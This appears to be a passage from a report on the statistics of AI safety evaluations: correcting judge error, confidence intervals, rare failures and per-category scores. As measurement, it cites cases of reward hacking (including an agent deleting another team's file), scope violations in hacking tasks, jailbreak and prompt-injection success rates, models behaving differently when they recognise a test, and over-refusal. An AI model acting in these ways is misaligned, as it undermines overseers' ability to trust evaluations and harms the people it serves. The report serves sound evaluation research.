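When harm is rare, specificity affects the estimate far more than sensitivity does, because nearly all the responses are harmless and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. For the judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a one-point drop in specificity lowers the estimate by about 1.4 points, to zero. A one-point drop in sensitivity raises it by only 0.02 points. Sensitivity still matters when it is very low, as in the first row, where the judge missed 70% of the harm.

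The correction can raise or lower a score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the rate at which the direction changes. The paper studies judges that mark answers as correct, and it treats a correct answer as the positive case. Here the positive case is an unsafe response, so the paper's sensitivity corresponds to specificity in this report, and its specificity to sensitivity. In this report's terms, the flagged share is too high when the true unsafe rate is below (1 − Sp) / [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)], and too low when it is above. For the judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, this threshold is 3.2%, so the judge makes a system look less safe than it is when the true unsafe rate is below 3.2%.

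A study of scientific peer review, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), shows the same pattern in real data. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviews of a paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Those figures put the turning point at about 20%, and the correction changed raw rates near there by less than one percentage point. It mattered much more at raw rates of 5% to 8%. For example, it would lower 5% to about 2%.

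### How uncertain the corrected score is

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, so the corrected score has more sources of chance error than the flagged share. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 responses, and people label a separate calibration set of 100 harmful and 400 harmless responses. The judge flags 70 of the harmful responses and 4 of the harmless ones.

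With n test responses, m₁ harmful calibration items and m₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Each term in the square brackets is the ordinary variance of a proportion, multiplied by a weight for how strongly that proportion affects the estimate. Here the test responses contribute about 44% of the variance, and uncertainty in specificity and sensitivity contributes 55% and 1%, respectively. The standard error is 0.96 percentage points, so a 95% interval is 1.4% plus or minus 1.9 points, or roughly 0 to 3.3% after removing the impossible negative values.

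This simple version can be too narrow when the calibration set is small. Lee and colleagues adjust it by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each calibration group, and about two flags and two passes to the test results. The adjusted interval is 0 to 3.4%, so the safety score could be anywhere from 96.6% to 100%. Treating the judge as perfect gave 1.2% to 3.1%, which wrongly appeared to rule out a true rate near zero.

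Most of this uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate from only 4 false alarms. Another set of 400 harmless responses could easily have produced 1 or 8, which would have changed the estimate to 2.5% or 0%, respectively. Even with an unlimited number of test prompts, the margin would still be about 1.4 points.

### How many labels, and which ones

In the running example, a developer with 10,000 test responses and 100 harmful calibration items would need nearly 1,000 harmless ones for a margin of one percentage point. Much smaller calibration sets can be enough for a rough estimate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels gave an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but such an interval would be useless for a rate near 2%.

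They also calculate how to divide the labels between harmless and harmful. For the judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, their rule gives about nine harmless labels for each harmful one. Splitting 500 labels evenly would give a margin of 2.2 points, while using 450 harmless and 50 harmful labels would reduce it to 1.8. Since testers don't know the error rates in advance, they suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 labels of each type.

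Finding the harmful responses is harder than this calculation implies. At a true unsafe rate of 1.4%, a developer would have to read about 7,000 random responses to find 100 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged responses would save time, but the judge's measured sensitivity would then be 100%, because the sample would exclude every harmful response it missed. The developer could instead use harmful responses from other systems, but the judge may recognise harm more easily in those. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend including responses from several models in the labelled set for this reason.

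Lee and colleagues tested the correction in 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 true accuracy rates. Each evaluation used 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. The corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

They then tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. The corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. Correction raised the share of trials that recovered the exact ranking from 0% to 37% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, but lowered it from 86% to 46% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and the small calibration set, 10% of the data, added more error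 than the correction removed. When they used 40% of the data for calibration, correction improved GPT-4.1's ranking as well.

Spending the whole budget on human labels is sometimes better than correcting a judge's scores. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges the team examined, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

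### Correcting with the average difference

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides corrections into those that model the judge's error rates, as Rogan-Gladen does, and those that don't. The best-known method that doesn't is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. It measures the average difference between the judge and people on a labelled sample, then applies that difference to the whole test:

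π = f + (share that people call harmful − share that the judge flags)

Both shares in the brackets come from the labelled sample. Suppose people label 500 further responses from the same system and call 9 of them harmful (1.8%), while the judge flags 12 of the same 500 (2.4%). The difference is −0.6 percentage points, so the developer would correct its flagged share from 2.0% to 1.4%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts with the share of the labelled sample that people flagged. It then takes the share of the test that the judge flagged, subtracts the share of the labelled sample that the judge flagged, and adds a fraction of the difference. The judge has no influence if the fraction is 0, and the result is ordinary PPI if it is 1. Testers choose the fraction that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge counts for less.

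*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labelled and test responses come from the same population. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ reaches the lowest possible variance under those conditions. The table applies the paper's formulas to a true unsafe rate of 1.4%, a judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 1,000 test responses and 500 randomly chosen human labels.

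| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.9 points |
| PPI | ±1.4 points |
| The 500 human labels alone | ±1.0 point |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 points |

The figures are approximate, because only about seven of the 500 labelled responses would be harmful. Even so, the developer would learn more from its human labels alone than from using them to correct the judge with Rogan-Gladen or ordinary PPI. Unlimited judge verdicts would only reduce the PPI++ margin to about 0.8 points. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity could reduce it to about 0.4.

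PPI requires the labelled sample to have the same rate of harm as the test, but calibration sets often contain extra harmful responses so that testers can measure sensitivity. If half of the 500 labelled responses were harmful, the judge would flag about 35.5% of the sample, and PPI would add 14.5 points to the flagged share, giving an estimate of 16.5% instead of 1.4%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 1.4%, because it uses the judge's separate error rates for harmful and harmless responses.

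Lee and colleagues base their claim of validity under distribution shift on this property. In their simulations, they kept true accuracy at 50% on the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% on the calibration set. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI and the other methods they compared did not. But the simulated judge had the same error rates on both sets. They acknowledge that the guarantee can fail if response length, style or prompt type affects the judge, and the evidence on stories, apologies and different models shows that such factors often do.

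### Checking a score against a safety limit

A developer may only need to know whether a system's true unsafe rate is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert that limit into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, then lower the converted limit to allow for chance variation in both the test set and the calibration set. They design the procedure so that a system whose true unsafe rate is at the original limit would pass only about 5% of the time.

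If the limit is 3%, the judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity should flag about 3.1% of responses from a system exactly at the limit. With the calibration set of 500, the allowance for chance lowers the pass mark to roughly 1.9%, so a system with 2.0% of its responses flagged fails. A test that treated the judge as perfect would have set the pass mark at 2.1% and passed the same system.

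For its experiments on human-labelled safety data, the team used two Llama models to judge responses from an older model, Alpaca-7B, to prompts in the SafeRLHF dataset. When the judge was reliable, the corrected test passed safe systems more often than a test using human labels alone, but PPI usually did better still. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and their main illustration uses a limit of 25%. A developer testing for harm rates near 2% would need to check that the 5% guarantee still holds.

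### When one set of error rates serves two systems

Reusing one calibration set saves labels, but the correction magnifies any change in the judge's error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If ΔSe and ΔSp are the system's sensitivity and specificity minus those from the calibration set, then in terms of harm:

error in the estimate = [π × ΔSe − (1 − π) × ΔSp] / J

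With a J of 0.2, the same mismatch causes an error five times as large as it would with a J of 1. Suppose a developer measures the judge's specificity as 99% on its old system, but it is only 98% on the new one. If 1.4% of the new system's responses are harmful, the corrected estimate will be 2.9%, about double the true rate, because the judge raises one more false alarm per 100 harmless responses than the developer measured.

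Reusing the error rates cannot correct a wrong ranking either. The correction divides the raw gap by J, which makes the gap larger but doesn't change which score is higher.

Fiedler found a severe case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and Mistral Large judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points when scored against the answer key.

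| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. Part of the judge's apparent inaccuracy may come from the study design. The judge saw the reasoning without the final answer letter, while the answer key marked only the letter, and a model can choose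 the right letter for bad reasons.

Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a correction. J should be well above zero for every system, and the difference in J between systems (ΔJ) should be close to zero. He treats the checks as warning signs, not as proof that the correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval that excluded zero, although the models were almost exactly level.

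ΔJ can also miss differences in error rates that matter for safety scores, because different combinations of sensitivity and specificity can give the same J. A judge with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity on one system, and 71% and 98% on another, would have the same J on both, but applying the first system's calibration to the second would add about 1.4 points to the second's unsafe rate. On Fiedler's engineering questions, the interval for Mistral Large's ΔJ included zero even though its specificity differed by 16 points between the two models. The shared correction turned a true gap of 1.2 points into one of 20.8. Testers measuring rare harm should therefore compare specificity directly.

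Testers who choose a judge by its J can also end up with a less precise estimate. Collot and colleagues, a team at Meta, argue for choosing the judge with the highest J, since J determines how much of a true difference between systems remains in the raw scores. In their safety example, 8.3% of the responses were violations. One judge had 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and another had 57% and 92%. The first has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, and would estimate a rate of 8.3% slightly more precisely. But at a rate of 2%, according to the variance formula, the second judge would give the slightly more precise estimate, because it raises fewer false alarms.

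Fiedler's paper ends with a checklist for reports that use a judge. It asks evaluators to:

1. Say what the score estimates, whether they corrected it and by which method.
2. Separate claims about one system from comparisons between systems.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and justify any sharing of it between systems.
4. Give confidence intervals and explain which sources of chance they include.
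5. Publish the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. Publish ΔJ, with an interval, for any comparison.
7. Weaken the claim when these checks show a problem, and avoid choosing the method that gives the most favourable result.

### A correction applied to a safety test

Fiedler's data concern correct answers, and the real data that Lee's team used concern preferences, but *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to a safety measure. It gave eight models 30 hacking tasks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defences. The instructions put certain systems or actions off limits, and a model could complete the task only by breaking those limits. The safety measure was how often each model stayed within them.

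An automatic check confirmed a violation whenever a model submitted a secret code hidden behind the boundary. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the remaining runs, since a model could cross the boundary without submitting the code. The team corrected only the judge's verdicts, because the automatic check had proved the other violations. For Claude Opus 4.8, the check confirmed violations in 9.4% of runs, and the judge flagged 22.7% of the rest. The correction raised the model's estimated compliance from 70.0% to 77.4%, with an interval of 63.2% to 90.8%.

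The team measured the judge's errors twice. On 100 runs that five people had labelled for a companion study, the judge caught every violation, but its specificity was 65.4%, based on only 26 compliant runs. An expert then labelled 100 of the benchmark's own runs without seeing the models' names or the judge's verdicts. Half were runs that the judge had flagged, so the team reweighted the results to match the full set. Specificity was 90.5%, and the expert found no violations that the judge had missed.

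The result depends on which of those two figures is used. With a specificity of 65.4%, the expected false alarms would exceed the judge's flags for six of the eight models, and the correction would remove every violation that only the judge had found. With 90.5%, it removes some of them for every model. The 100% sensitivity is also uncertain, because finding no violations in 50 runs that the judge had passed is compatible with violations in up to 7% of all such runs. A rate of 7% would put sensitivity at about 79%.

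Caldwell and colleagues publish the raw and corrected figures side by side and use the raw ones as their main result. That is sensible, because the correction applies one pair of error rates to all eight models and so relies on the assumption that Fiedler questions.

A negative estimate from the formula can also show that the calibration set doesn't match the test. Maple and colleagues measured the MLCommons panel's error rates on labelled responses that were probably harder to judge than the rest of the benchmark. The panel flagged 11.1% of responses to plain requests, and correcting that figure with those error rates gives an estimated unsafe rate of −59%. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero, as the code from Lee's team does, would report that no responses were unsafe. Testers should check the original estimate before replacing it with zero.

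*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that reviewed deployed customer-transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's specificity. If it flags none, a reader without human labels cannot put any upper limit on the true rate, because a judge that never flags anything would give the same result.

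### When to correct, recalibrate or withhold

Correction makes sense when people have labelled responses from the same system, to the same kinds of prompts, and the judge's false-alarm rate is clearly below the flagged share. PPI++ is the better method if the labelled responses are a random sample of the test responses. Rogan-Gladen is better if the labelled set contains extra harmful responses, as long as the judge's error rates carry over to the test. Either way, the developer should publish the flagged share beside the corrected rate.

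A developer should recalibrate separately for each system it compares, and again when the judge, the prompts or the style of the responses changes. Checking whether old error rates still apply can take more labels than estimating new ones. Testers would need about 2,300 responses labeled harmless from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 99% to 98%. Having people label all 1,000 test responses from both systems would take fewer labels.

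In the running example, the developer should withhold the corrected figure of "98.6% safe". Its calibration set gave 4 false alarms in 400, so the judge's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The judge flagged 2.0% of responses, which is within that range, so all 20 flags could be false alarms. The developer can still report that the true unsafe rate is probably no higher than 3.4%, if the judge's error rates apply to this system. If J might be zero, the flags are not reliable evidence of harm, and the developer should publish only the number of flags and the number of responses tested.

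## What one percentage hides even when the judge is right

A safety score can mislead even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the 20 responses that the judge flagged in the running example are exactly the 20 harmful ones. "98% safe" then correctly describes those 1,000 responses. But the developer wants to describe the system, and readers want to know how it will behave in use.

### How many independent cases a test contains

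Testers often calculate the confidence interval for a small proportion with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n responses is harmful, the 95% interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 20 failures in 1,000 responses, this gives 1.3% to 3.1%, almost the same as the exact method. Both methods assume that the responses are independent, which they would not be if the developer had written 100 prompts and collected ten responses to each. The formula for the effective number of judges also works for responses:

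effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of responses per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 responses give about as much precision as 182 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.7% to 5.2%. Collecting more responses to the same 100 prompts could not raise the effective sample size above 200. Using 1,000 different prompts with one response each would avoid the problem without adding responses.

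*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues for this kind of adjustment in language-model tests. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. When questions come in related groups, he recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within each group from the data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only 10%, so testers cannot apply the same adjustment to every test.

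*evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, warns that one model's scores from two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller measured the factor of three on different questions about the same passage, but *evalci* presents it as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. Repeated responses to one prompt could have a larger or smaller effect.

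Setting the tested model's temperature to 0 makes results more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce variation, because it changes the behaviour that the test measures. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts each produce a harmful response 20% of the time at the normal setting, so the developer would expect 20 failures. At temperature 0, the model might give only its most likely response to each of those prompts. If those responses were all safe, the score would rise to 100%.

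Testers can compare two systems more precisely by giving them the same prompts. Suppose System A fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and System B on 30. If the tester treats the two results as unrelated, the gap is 1.0 percentage point, plus or minus 1.4, which could easily be chance. But suppose both systems failed on the same 15 prompts, so that A alone failed on 5 and B alone on 15. Miller's paired method uses the difference on each prompt and gives a margin of 0.9 points, so the interval no longer includes zero.

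### When no response fails

A system can pass every test and still sometimes produce unsafe output. A system with a true unsafe rate of 0.3% would get through 1,000 independent tests without a failure about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit for 0 failures in 1,000 is about 0.3%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives this limit as roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. If the judge catches only half of all harm, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

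Repeated prompts weaken the result further. If the 1,000 responses came from 100 prompts, the tester could not estimate how strongly failures cluster, because there were no failures. A cautious tester would count only the 100 prompts, which raises the limit to about 3%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure.

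Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a related warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asks readers to consider that absence together with the remaining failures, the evidence on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard of model safeguards that estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, even for models where it had found none. It defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and estimated the cost of finding one at roughly $58 for Grok and $278 for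 Gemini. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost for those models above $14,200.

This is more informative than a score of 100%, because it shows how much effort the search took. But a lower limit on cost also needs a confidence level. If $14,200 is the amount FAR.AI spent without success, the same search would still find nothing 37% of the time on a model whose universal jailbreaks cost $14,200 each on average. At the usual 95% level, the lower limit would be about $4,700, which is still 17 times the cost for Gemini. The limit also applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, which were a selection of publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI warns that a clean result does not certify a model as secure.

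### Where the failures fall and how serious they are

The 1,000 prompts in the running example might cover ten categories of harm, with 100 prompts in each. If all 20 failures fall in one category, the system's failure rate in that category is 20%, with an interval of 13% to 29%.

Publishing a score for each category would reveal such a weakness, but each score would rest on only 100 prompts. A category with no failures could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. Chance can also create an apparent weak spot. If the true failure rate were 2% in all ten categories, at least one category would show five or more failures about 40% of the time. A tester who finds five failures in a category should therefore try new prompts on that topic before calling it a weakness, though chance could not plausibly explain 20.

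Treating all failures alike can also give the more dangerous system the higher score. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 prompts. One gives 20 mildly careless answers and scores 98%. The other gives eight careless answers and two sets of working instructions for a weapon, and scores 99%. The second system is worse if one set of weapon instructions matters more than six careless answers. A developer could give severe failures more weight, but the choice of weights is a value judgement and the total would still hide the two severe cases, so it is clearer to report them separately. A test of this size measures the rate of severe failures only roughly, since two failures in 1,000 give an interval of about 0.05% to 0.7%.

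Two systems with the same 2% failure rate can also differ in how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts, depending on how the failures are spread across requests. If every attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, ten attempts have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. But if 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, ten attempts at the same request are no better than one.

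Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that attackers given ten attempts at prompt injection succeeded about 50% of the time. In prompt injection, an attacker uses malicious instructions to get past a model's safeguards. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only 6.7% of the time, and a developer could publish that as "93% safe".

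Averages also hid failures in a competition held in March and April 2025. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models, all since replaced by newer versions. Attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average, but every model failed at least once in each of the four categories of behaviour. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material such as web pages or emails, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The 12.7% average also doesn't match the competition's totals of about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4%, so the organisers must have counted or weighted the attempts differently.

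### An average over different kinds of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones as part of a study of eight public safety benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 models to 5,255 prompts and analysed them with item response theory, a statistical method from human testing. It assigns each model an ability, θ, and each prompt a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a:

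P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

"Safe" here means whatever response the benchmark rewards. A model whose ability equals a prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of giving that response. If the prompt's discrimination is high, the chance rises steeply around that point, so the prompt separates models of similar ability well.

The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Then, using the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for benchmarks on which the same models tended to do well. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The table shows the three groups of benchmarks and the type of judge each benchmark uses.

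| Ability | Benchmarks | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model and classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Word matching |

The evidence for more than one ability is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some statistical criteria favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The groups also match the types of judge the benchmarks use, so the pattern may partly reflect the scoring method. That would help explain why Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, falls into the same group as a test of truthfulness.

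Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Two models could therefore get the same average across the three benchmarks, one by refusing too much and the other by refusing too little.

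Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scale raised the average correlation among the three scores from −0.18 to 0.78. The average of the scores after this reversal is a consistent measure of strictness, but it rewards over-refusal, so developers still need to publish the two refusal rates separately.

The study also found that testers could estimate all three abilities with 75 selected prompts, less than 2% of the full set. On models the researchers had held back, the resulting rankings correlated with the full rankings at 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random selections of the same size reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. This suggests that, for strictness and contextual harm, a small set works mostly because the prompts overlap, not because the other 98% cannot tell models apart.

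*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that choosing each prompt according to the model's earlier responses cut the number of prompts about a hundredfold on benchmarks where some prompts distinguished between models much better than others, but by less on other benchmarks. Short tests like these are useful for ranking models but poor at ruling out rare failures. Even if the 75 prompts were a random sample, a model that passed all of them could still have a failure rate of nearly 4%.

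### A small lead across 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without properly completing its task. iAfrica reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the same report.

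How much the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% means depends on the number of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, but does not say how many variants there are. With one variant per scenario, each model would have had 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. Five runs would be 4.0% rather than 4.1%, so Gray Swan may have used more variants, excluded some runs or weighted the results.

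If 125 runs is roughly right, the confidence interval is 0.1% to 4.4% for one failure and 1.7% to 9.0% for five. Two equally reliable models would produce a split at least as uneven as 1 to 5 about one time in five. Clustering of failures within scenarios makes the gap even less certain. A model that cheated only in the five runs of one scenario would have a rate of 4%, so one scenario could account for nearly the whole difference. Neither iAfrica nor Faisal gives a confidence interval.

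More variants would narrow the intervals, but those variants would still come from the same 25 scenarios. An earlier test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, used four scenarios, and its results depended heavily on prompt wording. A different set of scenarios could therefore change the order of the leading models.

The much larger gaps in the tracker are harder to dismiss. Even if the test contained only 25 independent cases, the interval would be about 1% to 20% for the two Claude models and 33% to 69% for Grok 4.7.

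The percentage also doesn't measure how much damage the cheating caused. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. An agent that found a harmless shortcut could raise the rate just as much.

Different models led on prompt injection. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* concludes that a model's performance can vary greatly with the type of test. Its figures show that the best model depends on which hazard matters to the user. They don't show that any one model's performance varies greatly, because Google's high reward-hacking rate and low prompt-injection rates belong to different models.

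### From a test rate to a rate in use

The failure rate on a test depends on the mix of prompts the testers chose. In the earlier example, each of the ten categories supplies 10% of the prompts. Suppose the system fails on 20% of requests about medicines and on nothing else. If those requests make up 0.1% of a general chatbot's traffic, its overall failure rate will be 0.02%. If they make up half of the traffic to a health app that uses the same system, the rate will be 10%. A developer can estimate the rate for a particular use by multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of real requests and adding the results. The estimate assumes that the test prompts resemble the real requests within each category.

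A safety percentage also depends on whether it counts responses or whole conversations. If a system has an independent 0.1% chance of giving a harmful response at each turn, about 2% of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one. A developer could therefore report the same behaviour as 99.9% safe per response or 98% safe per conversation. The chance of harm may also rise as a conversation continues. iAfrica reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in Gray Swan's tests.

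Safeguards outside the model can lower the rate. If a filter blocks 90% of the harmful responses in the running example, only two of the 20 will reach a user. But the filter may block a smaller share when attackers adapt. Help Net Security describes tests in which layered protections collapsed after attackers wrote prompts to defeat each filter in turn. A safety score measures the model alone if the filter was off during the test, or the model and filter together if it was on, but then only against the attacks that the testers tried.

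The deployed system can also change after the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same TruthfulQA questions to one model service two months apart, and its scored responses differed on 33.6% of the questions. Ordinary variation between repeated runs would have accounted for about 2%. The model's name had not changed, so a customer could have assumed that the old results still applied.

### Models that recognise a test

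The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured evaluation awareness before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a preview of Opus 4.5 and three other models would sabotage AI safety research. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and made up the results of their actions.

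The team found no confirmed sabotage. A language-model judge flagged a small share of the runs, but people reviewed a subset of these and judged every one they reviewed a false alarm. The text does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit like the 0.3% for 0 failures in 1,000. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 also often refused to do the research. A model that openly refuses a task has less opportunity to sabotage it secretly, so some runs provided weaker evidence than others.

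Opus 4.5 Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning (the working a model writes before it answers) and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These percentages don't measure how often a model changed its behaviour, because models often mentioned a test and then continued as if the situation were real. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers had no access to its reasoning.

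The rate also depends on how testers count conversations. The model running the simulation could return to an earlier point and try again, and often did so after a refusal or a mention of testing. Counting only the final attempt would therefore tend to give a lower rate than averaging over all attempts. Souly and colleagues distinguish these two measures and a third, which counts a case if any attempt includes a mention of testing.

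More realistic simulations can solve only part of the problem, because a realistic setting does not disguise a task that seems suspicious in itself. The team compared simulated runs of ordinary coding tasks with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The most accurate model identified the simulated run 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive.

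Souly and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage safety research. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident nobody will catch it, or in response to a trigger they did not try. They also tested a limited set of scenarios and did not cover other kinds of sabotage.

Evaluation awareness could change a score a little or a lot, depending on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model always behaves safely when it recognises a test, so that all 20 failures come from tests it did not recognise. If it recognised 17.1% of the tests, its failure rate on similar requests in real use would be about 2.4% instead of 2%. If it recognised 90%, the rate would be 20%. Recognition that testers cannot detect may therefore matter more than the mentions of testing they can count. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags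 gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can tell.

Testers can look for signs of altered behaviour in a model's pattern of responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They looked for response patterns that would be unlikely from a model of the same estimated ability, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. This caught 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious about one category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase made it extra cautious. It caught only 35% of runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because a consistently cautious model looks much like an ordinary strict one.

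Comparing a model with its own past results caught 84% of the consistently cautious runs. But this requires results from when the model behaved normally, which a model that has always been more cautious in tests would not have. The models in the experiment were also following an instruction, so the method might miss a model that had learned to hide the change.

Kumari reports that Anthropic is building test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them harder to recognise. The company also plans to use evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as data from monitoring models after release. Monitoring covers the requests people actually make, but it still needs a judge to identify harmful responses, and testers would have to measure that judge's error rates on real traffic.

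## When developers judge their own systems

A developer that tests its own system defines harm, selects the prompts, picks the judge, sets the threshold and chooses which results to publish. The developer can make each choice honestly and still raise the score. The table applies one choice at a time to the running example, in which 20 flags in 1,000 responses gave "98% safe".

| Decision | A defensible choice | New result |
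|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Exclude information that any public library holds, which covers 8 of the flagged responses | 12 flags in 1,000, or 98.8% |
| Prompts | Add 1,000 everyday requests so that the test resembles real traffic, with no new flags | 20 flags in 2,000, or 99.0% |
| Judge | Use the judge that agrees best with the company's policy staff, which flags 13 | 98.7% |
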